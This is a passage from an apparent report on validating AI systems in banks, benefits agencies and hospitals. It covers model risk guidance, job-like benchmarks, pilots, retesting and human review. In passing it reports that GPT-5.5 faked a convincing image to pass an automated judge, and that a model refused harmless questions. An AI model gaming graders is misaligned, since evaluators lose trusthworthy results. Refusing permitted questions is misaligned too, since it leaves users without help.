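Validators can do more with the parts the bank built itself. They can check that the search component finds the current fee schedule, that the instructions match the bank's policy, and that the software can't issue a refund. They can also give the same complaints to a second language model and review the cases where the two disagree about whether the bank owes a refund. SR 26-2 suggests this kind of comparison as one alternative when theory is of little help. It won't reveal mistakes that both models make, and models trained on similar text may well make the same ones.

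The bank can test the system on unseen data, and its own complaints are good material because they are private. It could hold back several hundred that arrived after the developers finished writing the instructions, much like an out-of-time test. A representative set is harder to choose for complaints than for loans. The default model receives the same short list of facts about every applicant, and software can reject an impossible value such as an age of 200. But a complaint can contain anything, and one letter might dispute a fee, mention a death in the family and accuse a branch manager of lying.

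One solution is to accept fewer kinds of input. The bank could have software sort complaints first and send the model only those about a single fee. The bank would then need to test the sorting too, because a fraud complaint sorted as a fee complaint could get a useless reply.

Outcomes analysis is the validation step that applies least well to language models. The default model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a year later the bank knows whether the borrower did. A draft reply to a complaint contains no estimate to check, many different replies could be right, and no single later event shows whether the bank sent a good one. The bank could count how many customers complain again, but this is weak evidence. Suppose it sends 10,000 replies, 3% of which are wrong. Perhaps 30% of customers who get a wrong reply complain again, while 5% of the others do so because they dislike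 a correct answer. Only 90 of the 575 repeat complaints would then follow a wrong reply.

| | 3% of replies wrong | 6% of replies wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat complaints after a wrong reply | 90 | 180 |
| Repeat complaints after a correct reply | 485 | 470 |
| All repeat complaints | 575 | 650 |
| Wrong replies nobody complains about | 210 | 420 |

The error rate doubles, but repeat complaints rise by only 13% because most customers who got a wrong reply never complain again. The bank might easily attribute that rise to a busy month.

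The best substitute is probably to have experts grade a random sample of unedited drafts against the fee policy. This is a weaker check than comparing estimates with defaults, because it measures only whether the drafts agree with the bank's experts, who may have misread the policy themselves. The bank should look separately for rare, serious errors. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could do material harm.

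The bank can keep effective challenge in full because it doesn't depend on the technology. The validators would need to understand complaints as well as statistics, so the bank might pair a model validator with an experienced complaints handler.

Independent validation may matter more for the complaint system than for the default model. Borrowers' later defaults will reveal whether developers judged a default model too leniently, but nothing similar may happen if they grade their own system's letters too leniently. This makes it awkward that SR 26-2 puts less emphasis than SR 11-7 did on separating validators from developers.

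Banks can also approve a language model with limits on its use, as they do with other models. The validators could allow drafts about overdraft and late-payment fees, exclude complaints worth more than $500, and require an employee to approve every letter. Many banks need to monitor language models more often than they are used to. Orrick describes fixed validation cycles that banks built around the 2011 guidance, but a supplier can change a language model several times between yearly reviews, and each change may call for a new test.

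### What banks do in practice

Banks seem to have published very little about how they validate language models, so it is hard to tell how many follow steps like these. Most of the evidence comes from regulators and consultants, who describe the industry in general terms.

In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk management from 10 UK banks and building societies. They confirmed that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how firms classify, list, monitor and validate it. Their admission carries some weight because they are responsible for this work, although the meeting's confidentiality rules prevent anyone from connecting a gap to a particular bank.

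The same month, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, discussed AI with 21 firms (PRA (2025)). *The PRA's AI roundtable*, an account by the consultancy Jaywing, reports that the regulator had found firms applying several core expectations inconsistently, particularly where AI was opaque, uncertain or quick to change. Both consultancies advise banks on such problems and so have a reason to emphasize them, but their accounts agree.

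An American Banker article claims that most US institutions have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a ban on the rest, but it gives no figures. If the claim is right, many banks control which tools their employees use but may not know how well those tools do any particular job.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have mostly kept AI in their model risk guidance or written separate guidance for it. The table applies CRA's comparison to the complaint system.

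| Country | Main guidance | Does it cover the complaint system? |
|---|---|---|
| US | SR 26-2 | No; the bank chooses its own controls |
| UK | SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Probably, at the banks it applies to |
| Canada | Guideline E-23, due to take effect in 2027 | Almost certainly |
| Singapore | AI-specific guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore | Probably, as an AI use |

The UK's SS1/23 sets out five principles for managing models. The PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* slides (2025) describe it as covering all types of model, but the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) limits it to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A smaller bank without that permission could use the same complaint system without being covered by SS1/23. Where SS1/23 applies, it sets a stronger expectation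 than SR 26-2, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it has "enforcement bite".

Canada's definition of a model is the broadest. According to CRA, it covers practically any algorithm that turns data into an output, including AI that nobody can fully explain. This avoids arguments about whether a letter is a quantitative estimate, but a bank could end up with hundreds of minor tools in its inventory, so it is important to separate the significant ones from the rest. Singapore's guidance also starts with an inventory and an assessment of materiality, and adds fairness and explainability.

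The UK's approach hasn't yet produced consistent validation. SS1/23 had been in force for well over a year when the PRA found firms applying it unevenly to AI. Firms may need more time, or principles written for numerical models may give too little guidance on testing a system that writes. But most firms at a separate series of meetings saw no need yet for detailed guidance specific to AI, according to an April 2026 letter to the UK's finance minister from Breeden and Woods, two senior Bank of England officials. Regulated firms rarely ask for more regulation, so this is only modest evidence that the existing principles are enough.

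### Room to adapt, or a gap?

The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for any fixed framework to keep up. It also credits the new guidance with recognizing that a bank takes a risk when it doesn't use a model. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter regulation of low-risk AI.

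The complaint system gives this side some support. A validator required to do outcomes analysis on draft letters might report the number of repeat complaints, and managers might wrongly take a steady number as proof that the letters were accurate. CRA similarly thinks that telling banks to apply the same principles would help them little in practice.

Critics mostly object that regulators removed SR 11-7 without replacing it. American Banker's first article makes this argument, while accepting that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly and was slowing down careful projects. Its main concern is agents. SR 11-7 expected each model to have a named owner, an independent validator and performance limits. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. State attorneys general also disagree with the federal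 regulators and want Congress to take the opposite approach, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The regulators had good reason not to prescribe particular tests for language models, because the technology is changing quickly. They could still have kept the inventory, the statement of purpose and the independent reviewer, which would be useful however the technology developed. The OCC's November framework takes roughly this approach, but only as advice to examiners.

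The exclusion may change banks' legal position less than critics suggest. SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators can act against unsafe practices whether or not a language model is involved. The exclusion could matter more inside banks. Orrick notes that the old guidance led banks to spend heavily on validation, presumably because heads of validation could cite it when they asked for staff. A validator who wants three complaints experts to spend a week grading letters can't cite SR 26-2, and will have to persuade the bank that finding the errors is worth the experts' time.

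## Do test results and pilots predict performance on the job?

Suppose the bank does pay its experts to grade draft letters, and they approve 97%. The letters customers receive could still be worse. The test cases may have been easier than the work, the system may write a good letter most times but not every time, and staff or customers may use it in ways the testers never did. A well-designed pilot can catch these problems, but many pilots can't show whether the system made anything better.

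### From a benchmark to the work

Public benchmarks are usually further from the job than an organization's own tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks presented at leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024 for signs of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what its makers intend it to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 41% included constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe.

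The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam written for students without calculators. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle harder arithmetic. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so buyers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. About 53% offered some evidence of validity, but the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as benchmark creators' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well.

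Several groups have built tests from professional work. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these, other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the expert's. By April 2026 the figure for GPT-5.5 was 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

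Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. At first, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026.

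GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the same index, although it scored 84.9% on GDPval. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, while the index mostly asks for things like animations, floor plans and product designs. The index's projects also took people longer, 29 hours on average compared with 7, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that took people longest. Each score is therefore little help in judging a model for the other kind of work, whether an architect is relying on GDPval or an agency is using the index to choose a model for letters to claimants.

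| Test | Source of tasks | Graders | Top score found | What the tasks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Experts comparing unlabeled work | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | Conversation, unwritten knowledge, personal data |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished projects, mostly freelance | People comparing AI and human work | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Projects that require dealing with other people |
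| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | AI model with a checklist | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) | Web access, back-and-forth with a client |
| DAYJOB | Healthcare and finance professionals | AI model with a checklist | 24.7% and 23.9% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) | Clarifying questions, web access |

The APEX-Agents figures come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which compares APEX-Agents with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect systems with better scores to be more useful, but they don't expect the scores to show that AI can do a whole job. In all three tests, the system gets one set of instructions and submits one result, whereas a worker usually goes back to the client with questions and drafts.

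### Short requests and wrong assumptions

In *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) tried to make task instructions more like those people get at work. Instructions for the public GDPval tasks average 337 words and usually come with no more than one file. Those for DAYJOB's healthcare tasks average 49 words and come with an average of 20 files, many of them irrelevant or out of date. The difference probably matters, because Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when given less context.

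Some of the requests also contain a mistake. In one, an urgent-care clinician asks for a reading of the lab results before sending home a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial weakness. The patient's chart mentions neck pain and slurred speech, possible signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that the cause might be vascular, but it also concluded, "I shouldn't question the diagnosis unless necessary," and still found it reasonable to discharge the patient.

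Claimants make wrong assumptions too. Someone might ask how soon they can apply for food benefits after spending their savings down to $3,000. An assistant could explain the application process perfectly without mentioning that savings don't affect eligibility in their state.

DAYJOB's low scores partly reflect strict marking. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and half of the healthcare tasks have more than 47. A system with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 47 criteria would pass about 24% of attempts. When Finley and colleagues accepted attempts that met 90% of the criteria, the best healthcare score rose from 24.7% to 62.4%. But all criteria count equally, so an attempt could miss the most important one and still reach 90%. The paper also gives no pass rate for human professionals, who might miss some criteria too.

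### What job-like tests still miss

One GDPval task comes fairly close to the work of the claimant assistant. The model plays a service representative at a government agency and writes a single email answering a question about the Thrift Savings Plan, a retirement plan for federal employees. It can look up the plan on the web. A benefits assistant, however, may need a state's unpublished memos, and it has to find out facts that the claimant didn't think to mention.

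The person may also have asked for the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval doesn't test that decision because its tasks start after someone has made it.

Few of these tests check whether a system stays within its authority. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of professional tasks and finds a safety component in only one, AutomationBench, which includes business rules the system must follow and misleading records. A high score on the other six is therefore poor evidence that a system will refuse to promise a claimant something only the agency can grant.

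The samples for any one job are also small. GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, and only five of them are public. Even a model that did all 30 perfectly could have a failure rate of nearly 10% on similar tasks. An agency would still have to decide whether its own tasks were similar.

Two models can also score about the same on one job-like test and far apart on another. *Agents' Last Exam*, which *DeliverBench* (2026) describes as a set of expert-designed tasks with professional outputs, now has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of one task. On DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, Opus 5.5 passes 24.7% and GPT-6 Astra 11.6%. A hospital that saw only the first result would see little reason to prefer either model.

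Job-like tests are still much better than exam questions for deciding which models to try. A buyer could find the test closest to its own work, read some of the public tasks and shortlist three or four models that do well. It should then choose between them based on how they perform on its own cases.

### From one good answer to consistent work

Most published scores show how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models are right. It contains 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row.

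| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times in a row | Right 16 times across a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
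| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models were the most consistent of the 18 tested. They scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5, which leads both halves of DAYJOB, came twelfth. It was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure, partly because it refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless.

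The two GPT-6.2 models score almost the same on single tries, but Astra gets the same few questions wrong every time, while Sol more often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. An agency using Sol might do better to ask each question several times and refer the claimant when the answers differ.

Testing different wordings of a question can matter as much as repeating it. When one of the top 12 models failed in a group of four versions, it usually failed only one and got the other three right every time. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. If the agency tests only one wording of its question about appeal deadlines, it could easily pick one the model answers correctly and miss the failure.

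Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so their test is harder for models than everyday work would be, and the 86% isn't an estimate of reliability in ordinary use. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. These matter little for an assistant that only reads typed questions, but they could matter a lot if claimants send photographs of letters and payslips. The nine most consistent models scored 83% to 97% on the text groups and 64% to 89% on the groups with images.

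The result also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models, because the human volunteers had one try at each question rather than 16. They worked without calculators or other tools and got 90.8% of the original questions right, a lower score than the leading models. A caseworker who answers the same question all day will also slip occasionally, so an agency that wants to compare its staff with a model has to ask them some questions repeatedly too.

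### From the model to the people who use it

Even a consistent model may not help the people who use it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) describes a randomized experiment led by the University of Oxford. In it, 1,298 members of the British public read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in April or May 2024. A control group could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

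| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details when they described the problem. In other conversations, a relevant condition appeared in the model's replies but not in the participant's final answer. A test that grades the model's reply to the whole scenario misses both problems.

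The researchers also had AI models play the participants, and the results poorly predicted how real people did. This is a reason to be cautious about tests like Public Benefits Bench, where an AI model plays the claimant. A simulated claimant can answer every follow-up question clearly and read every reply to the end, while a real one may be on a bus, have trouble with the language or not know what "gross income" means.

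The Oxford percentages are not a reliable guide to today's models, which have more medical knowledge and are generally better at asking questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are really ill might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. But better medical knowledge won't help when a person leaves out the symptom that matters. Only repeating the experiment with current models can show how much of the gap remains.

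The claimant agency could run a small version of this experiment before release. It would give people from outside the agency a description of a household, let them use the assistant, and ask them to write down whether the household qualifies and what it should do next. It would also give the assistant the full description directly. If the assistant gets 95% of the cases right but its users get only 60%, the agency should probably work on the questions the assistant asks and the layout of its replies before buying a better model.

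### What a pilot can add

A pilot uses the job's real cases, so it can reveal problems that testers didn't think of. The three main designs answer different questions.

In a silent run, the assistant drafts an answer to each incoming question while a caseworker replies as usual. Claimants never see the drafts, so the test poses no risk to them. Experts later grade both answers without knowing who wrote which, which gives the agency the assistant's error rate and a caseworker baseline from the same cases. But the assistant can't ask the claimant anything, because the caseworker is having the conversation. The agency therefore learns little from a silent run about the problem the Oxford study found.

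GOV.UK Chat's pilots were limited releases, in which some real users get the system. Government Digital Service could learn what people asked, and its assessors could grade the answers. The number of questions per person, about 2.4 in the web version and 4.2 in the four-week app version, is harder to interpret. People may have asked more because the answers were useful, or because the first answer didn't help. An accuracy score of 90% also can't show whether users ended up better informed than if they had read ordinary GOV.UK pages.

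A randomized rollout can show whether the assistant changes outcomes, because people are randomly chosen to get it first. An agency might offer the assistant to half of the people who visit its website and count how many in each half later call with the same problem, miss a deadline or win an appeal. If 10% normally call back, the agency would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, with about 10,000 users, was large enough for such a comparison, but its app pilot, with 641, was not. An agency that introduces the assistant office by office would need more people, since claimants at the same office tend to have similar problems.

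Randomizing needn't delay deployment, because few agencies can introduce a system everywhere on the same day. Some offices will have to wait anyway, and the agency can draw lots to decide which. The main drawback is that outcomes such as appeals may take months, and by then the agency may have moved to another model.

### Two trials of Microsoft Copilot

The British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, show how much the choice of measure matters. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

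These savings came from surveys that asked people to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In early 2025, the research group METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but the recorded times showed they had been 19% slower. Today's tools may well speed up the same programmers, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat estimates of time saved as measurements.

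The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of Copilot during the same months. It had 1,000 licenses and gave most of them to volunteers. The evaluators surveyed users and watched people do a few set tasks. Copilot users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, though they saved very little time on the emails. They made slides faster but worse, and they analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time people saved had made the department more productive.

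Only a few tasks were observed, so they don't prove that Copilot was bad at spreadsheets in general, and the product has changed since. The two evaluations don't directly contradict each other, because people can save 26 minutes a day without their department producing more, for example if they spend the time checking their work or leave earlier. Those could be good reasons to buy the product, but a department that wants to clear a backlog needs to count the cases it clears.

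Neither trial measured how often Copilot's output was wrong across the work people used it for. A high satisfaction score can't substitute for that measurement, because users don't notice every error.

### Why a pilot can look better than the rollout

People who volunteer for a pilot tend to be more interested in the tool and may have more work that suits it, so the pilot can overstate how much time other staff would save. Suppose 20% of an agency's staff volunteer and save 30 minutes a day each, while the other 80% would save 10. If the agency bought licenses for everyone based on the pilot, it would expect to save 30 minutes per person but would save an average of 14.

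The agency can avoid this by choosing participants at random from all the staff who would eventually get the tool. If it wants to give the tool only to volunteers, it can recruit twice as many as it needs and choose half of them at random. The result would then apply to volunteers, which may be enough for the agency's purposes.

A short pilot could also overstate or understate a tool's eventual benefit, because some people try a new tool for everything in the first few weeks and later stop, while others are slow at first because they are still learning. The agency should look at results week by week and extend the pilot if they are still changing. It also matters whether staff check the output as carefully in the third month as in the first.

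If a pilot has no comparison group, something other than the assistant may explain a change in results. For example, if repeat calls fall by 15% during a pilot that begins just after the busiest month for renewals, they might have fallen as much without the assistant. Comparing the results with the same months of the previous year helps, unless the rules or the number of claimants have changed since. Comparing people who chose to use the assistant with people who chose to phone is worse, because the callers probably have harder problems.

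Pilots are also too small to find most rare errors. If an assistant gives seriously wrong advice once in 1,000 answers, a pilot with 2,670 questions, like GOV.UK Chat's in-app pilot, would contain about three such answers. An agency that graded a random tenth of all the answers would most likely find none of the three. The agency therefore still needs its separate test for severe errors, even if the pilot goes well.

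### When the model changes after approval

Test results can stop applying even if the organization changes nothing, because suppliers often retire old models, and some send requests for the old model to its replacement. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose the questions for their exam, but before they began the main tests, Google retired that model and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

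A supplier can also change how the same model runs. Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% at its highest setting and 35.3% at its lowest. A supplier that lowered the setting to save money could make its product much less consistent, and customers might notice only that the answers came faster.

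Newer models are usually better, but not for every use. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At the lowest, the newer model scored 74.3% and the older one 80.9%. The drop at the lowest setting is small enough that chance could explain it, but an agency that runs its assistant at low effort to keep replies quick still shouldn't assume the upgrade will help.

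Buyers can ask for a fixed version of the model, and should usually take it if the supplier offers one. This only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. The documents the assistant searches will also change, even if the model doesn't.

### What retesting involves

When the model changes, the agency should run its secret test questions on both versions and compare the answers question by question. For example, an agency with 500 questions might get these invented results.

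| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 440 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 25 | 15 |

Accuracy has risen from 92% to 93%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The 20 questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong matter more. The agency could reasonably accept the update if they are spread over many minor topics, but if eight of them are about appeal deadlines, it should refuse the update or send questions on that topic to staff.

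Some of the changes will be ordinary variation, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. To find out how many, the agency can run the old version twice and compare the results. If 40 answers switch between right and wrong without an update, the 45 switches in the table are not unusual. If only five do, the update has changed the assistant's behavior even though the overall score has barely moved. The agency has to run this comparison before the supplier withdraws the old version, which is one reason to ask for notice in the contract.

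The agency may also have to check its grader again. If experts need five minutes for each answer, grading 500 takes them about 42 hours, so most teams will want a model to do some of it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate on four older systems matched that of human evaluators, at about 3%. On newer models, it wrongly passed many more projects, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen how crude it was.

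The judge still ranked the models roughly correctly, so an agency could use a similar judge to see whether a new version is better than the old one. To decide whether the new version meets a fixed threshold, the agency needs experts to grade a fresh sample of answers.

After a security fix that doesn't change the model, 50 questions on the most serious risks may be enough. A new model should get the full set, including the cases where the assistant should refuse or refer, because an update can make it refuse harmless questions as well as answer ones it shouldn't. If the new version asks claimants different questions or lays out its replies differently, the agency should also repeat the small experiment with users. If suppliers release new models every few months, the agency will need an annual budget for retesting and someone with the authority to keep the old version running until the results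 are in.

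## Does human review make up for a system's errors?

Many organizations approve a system they know makes mistakes because a person will check its output before anyone acts on it. VA's leaders relied on this review for their chat tools, as Ontario did for its scribes. Regulation can depend on it too. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports the British regulator's 2026 position that a scribe isn't a medical device if it summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review. Review removes errors, but in some experiments people missed half or more of them. An organization that hasn't measured its own reviewers can't know how many they miss.

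### The case for relying on review

A reviewer often knows things the system doesn't. The clinician was in the room with the patient, and a caseworker can read the state memos that the claimant assistant can't open. The reviewer could also lose a license or a job over a mistake. Review doesn't have to be perfect, because people already make mistakes when they do the work themselves. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each clinical note written by a person.

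Human review has sometimes worked very well. *For the record*, an overview of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Drafts from language models may be harder to correct because their mistakes usually fit the sentence around them, whereas a misrecognized word often produces nonsense that a reader notices.

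### How many errors remain

The number of errors that get past review depends on three things:

errors remaining = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If a system drafts 10,000 notes for a hospital and 5% contain a serious error, clinicians who catch 70% of those errors will miss 150. That would still be an improvement if clinicians working alone would leave a serious error in 3% of notes, or 300 in total. In that case, using the system results in fewer errors as long as reviewers catch more than 40% of the errors in its drafts.

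The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly change something important in 1% of the 9,500 correct notes, they add 95 errors.

Review also takes time:

net time saved = drafting time saved − checking time

Reviewers who check more carefully catch a larger share of errors but take longer. Suppose a clinician needs six minutes to write a note unaided (this figure and those below are invented).

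| How the clinician checks the draft | Minutes per note | Share of errors caught | Hours saved on 10,000 notes | Serious errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at it | 0.5 | 20% | 917 | 400 |
| Reads it through | 2 | 50% | 667 | 250 |
| Compares it with the recording | 5.5 | 80% | 83 | 100 |

A hospital could reasonably choose any of these ways of working. But a business case that combines the time savings in the first row with the error rate in the last describes one that nobody uses.

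AI drafts may save little time when people have to edit them. *For the record* reports that editing a scribe draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply to a patient's message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Timothy Burdick, a doctor who helped study AI drafts at Dartmouth, told Today's Hospitalist that editing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it from scratch.

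### What clinicians have to catch

The hallucination and omission rates that VA's inspectors cited come from Asgari and colleagues. The researchers had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes on 25 mock consultations in each of 18 set-ups, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

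| | Number | Out of | Rate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 (17%) |

The two rates have different denominators, so errors per note are easier to compare. On average, a note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and left out 3.8 sentences it should have covered. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three quarters of the major errors. If reviewers had caught 70% of the 370 major errors, 111 would have remained, or about one for every four notes.

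These figures are averages over good and bad set-ups. One set-up produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, while another produced two, with no major omissions. The researchers were developing their own product, and the model is now old.

Newer AI scribes still make many mistakes. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that AI models confirmed in a strict check, and two clinicians who reviewed a sample of these errors agreed with nearly all of them. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls. A clinician who reads that section should spot the mistake immediately.

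The 31.3% figure depends heavily on the standard for counting errors. When Fox and colleagues applied different standards to a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital therefore has to define a serious error before it can measure what share its clinicians catch.

### Why omissions are easy to miss

A reviewer can check a false statement in a note against the recording or their memory of the visit. If the note omits an allergy, there is no statement to check, so the reviewer has to think to look for allergies.

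AI reviewers find it very hard to notice missing items. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models checked answer keys that researchers had altered. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong items added but only 10% to 15% of the valid items removed.

The evidence about human reviewers is less clear. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to check drafted replies to 18 patient messages (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors didn't deal with the errors adequately, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor sent no replies containing errors, according to Medical Economics.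 Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

The doctors therefore caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. At that rate, between 325 and 375 of the hospital's 500 serious errors would remain, instead of 150. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. It also cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. People clearly miss many omissions, but it isn't certain that they miss them more often than other errors.

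Biro's experiment was small, and the patients were fictitious, so the doctors lacked the personal knowledge that is supposed to make review work. Clinicians may do better when they review notes from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians rated 356 of their AI-drafted notes for errors and reported accidental omissions in 18%. But the survey asked them to look for omissions and covered under 5% of the notes they produced with the AI scribe, so they may have read the rest less carefully.

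### Why reviewers may catch a smaller share of rare errors

People can also come to trust a system that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, but a similar effect seems likely with one.

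A clinician who checks 20 notes a day sees a serious error about once a day if the error rate is 5%. At 0.1%, the clinician sees one about every 50 working days and finds nothing on the other 49, so it would be natural to start skimming. If a better model cut a hospital's error rate from 5% to 2%, but the share of errors caught fell from 70% to 25%, reviewers would miss 150 errors per 10,000 notes, the same number as before.

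It is uncertain how quickly this happens with language models. Because of it, experiments may overstate how well people review in practice, since researchers include far more errors than a good system makes. In Biro's study, 22% of the drafts contained an error. But participants in a simulation may also be less careful than clinicians whose own patients could be hurt.

Clinicians don't always defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help before the consultation with notes by doctors who didn't, and found no detectable difference. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot wholesale. It doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes, because the study didn't compare how they responded to right and wrong advice.

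### Following biased recommendations in hiring

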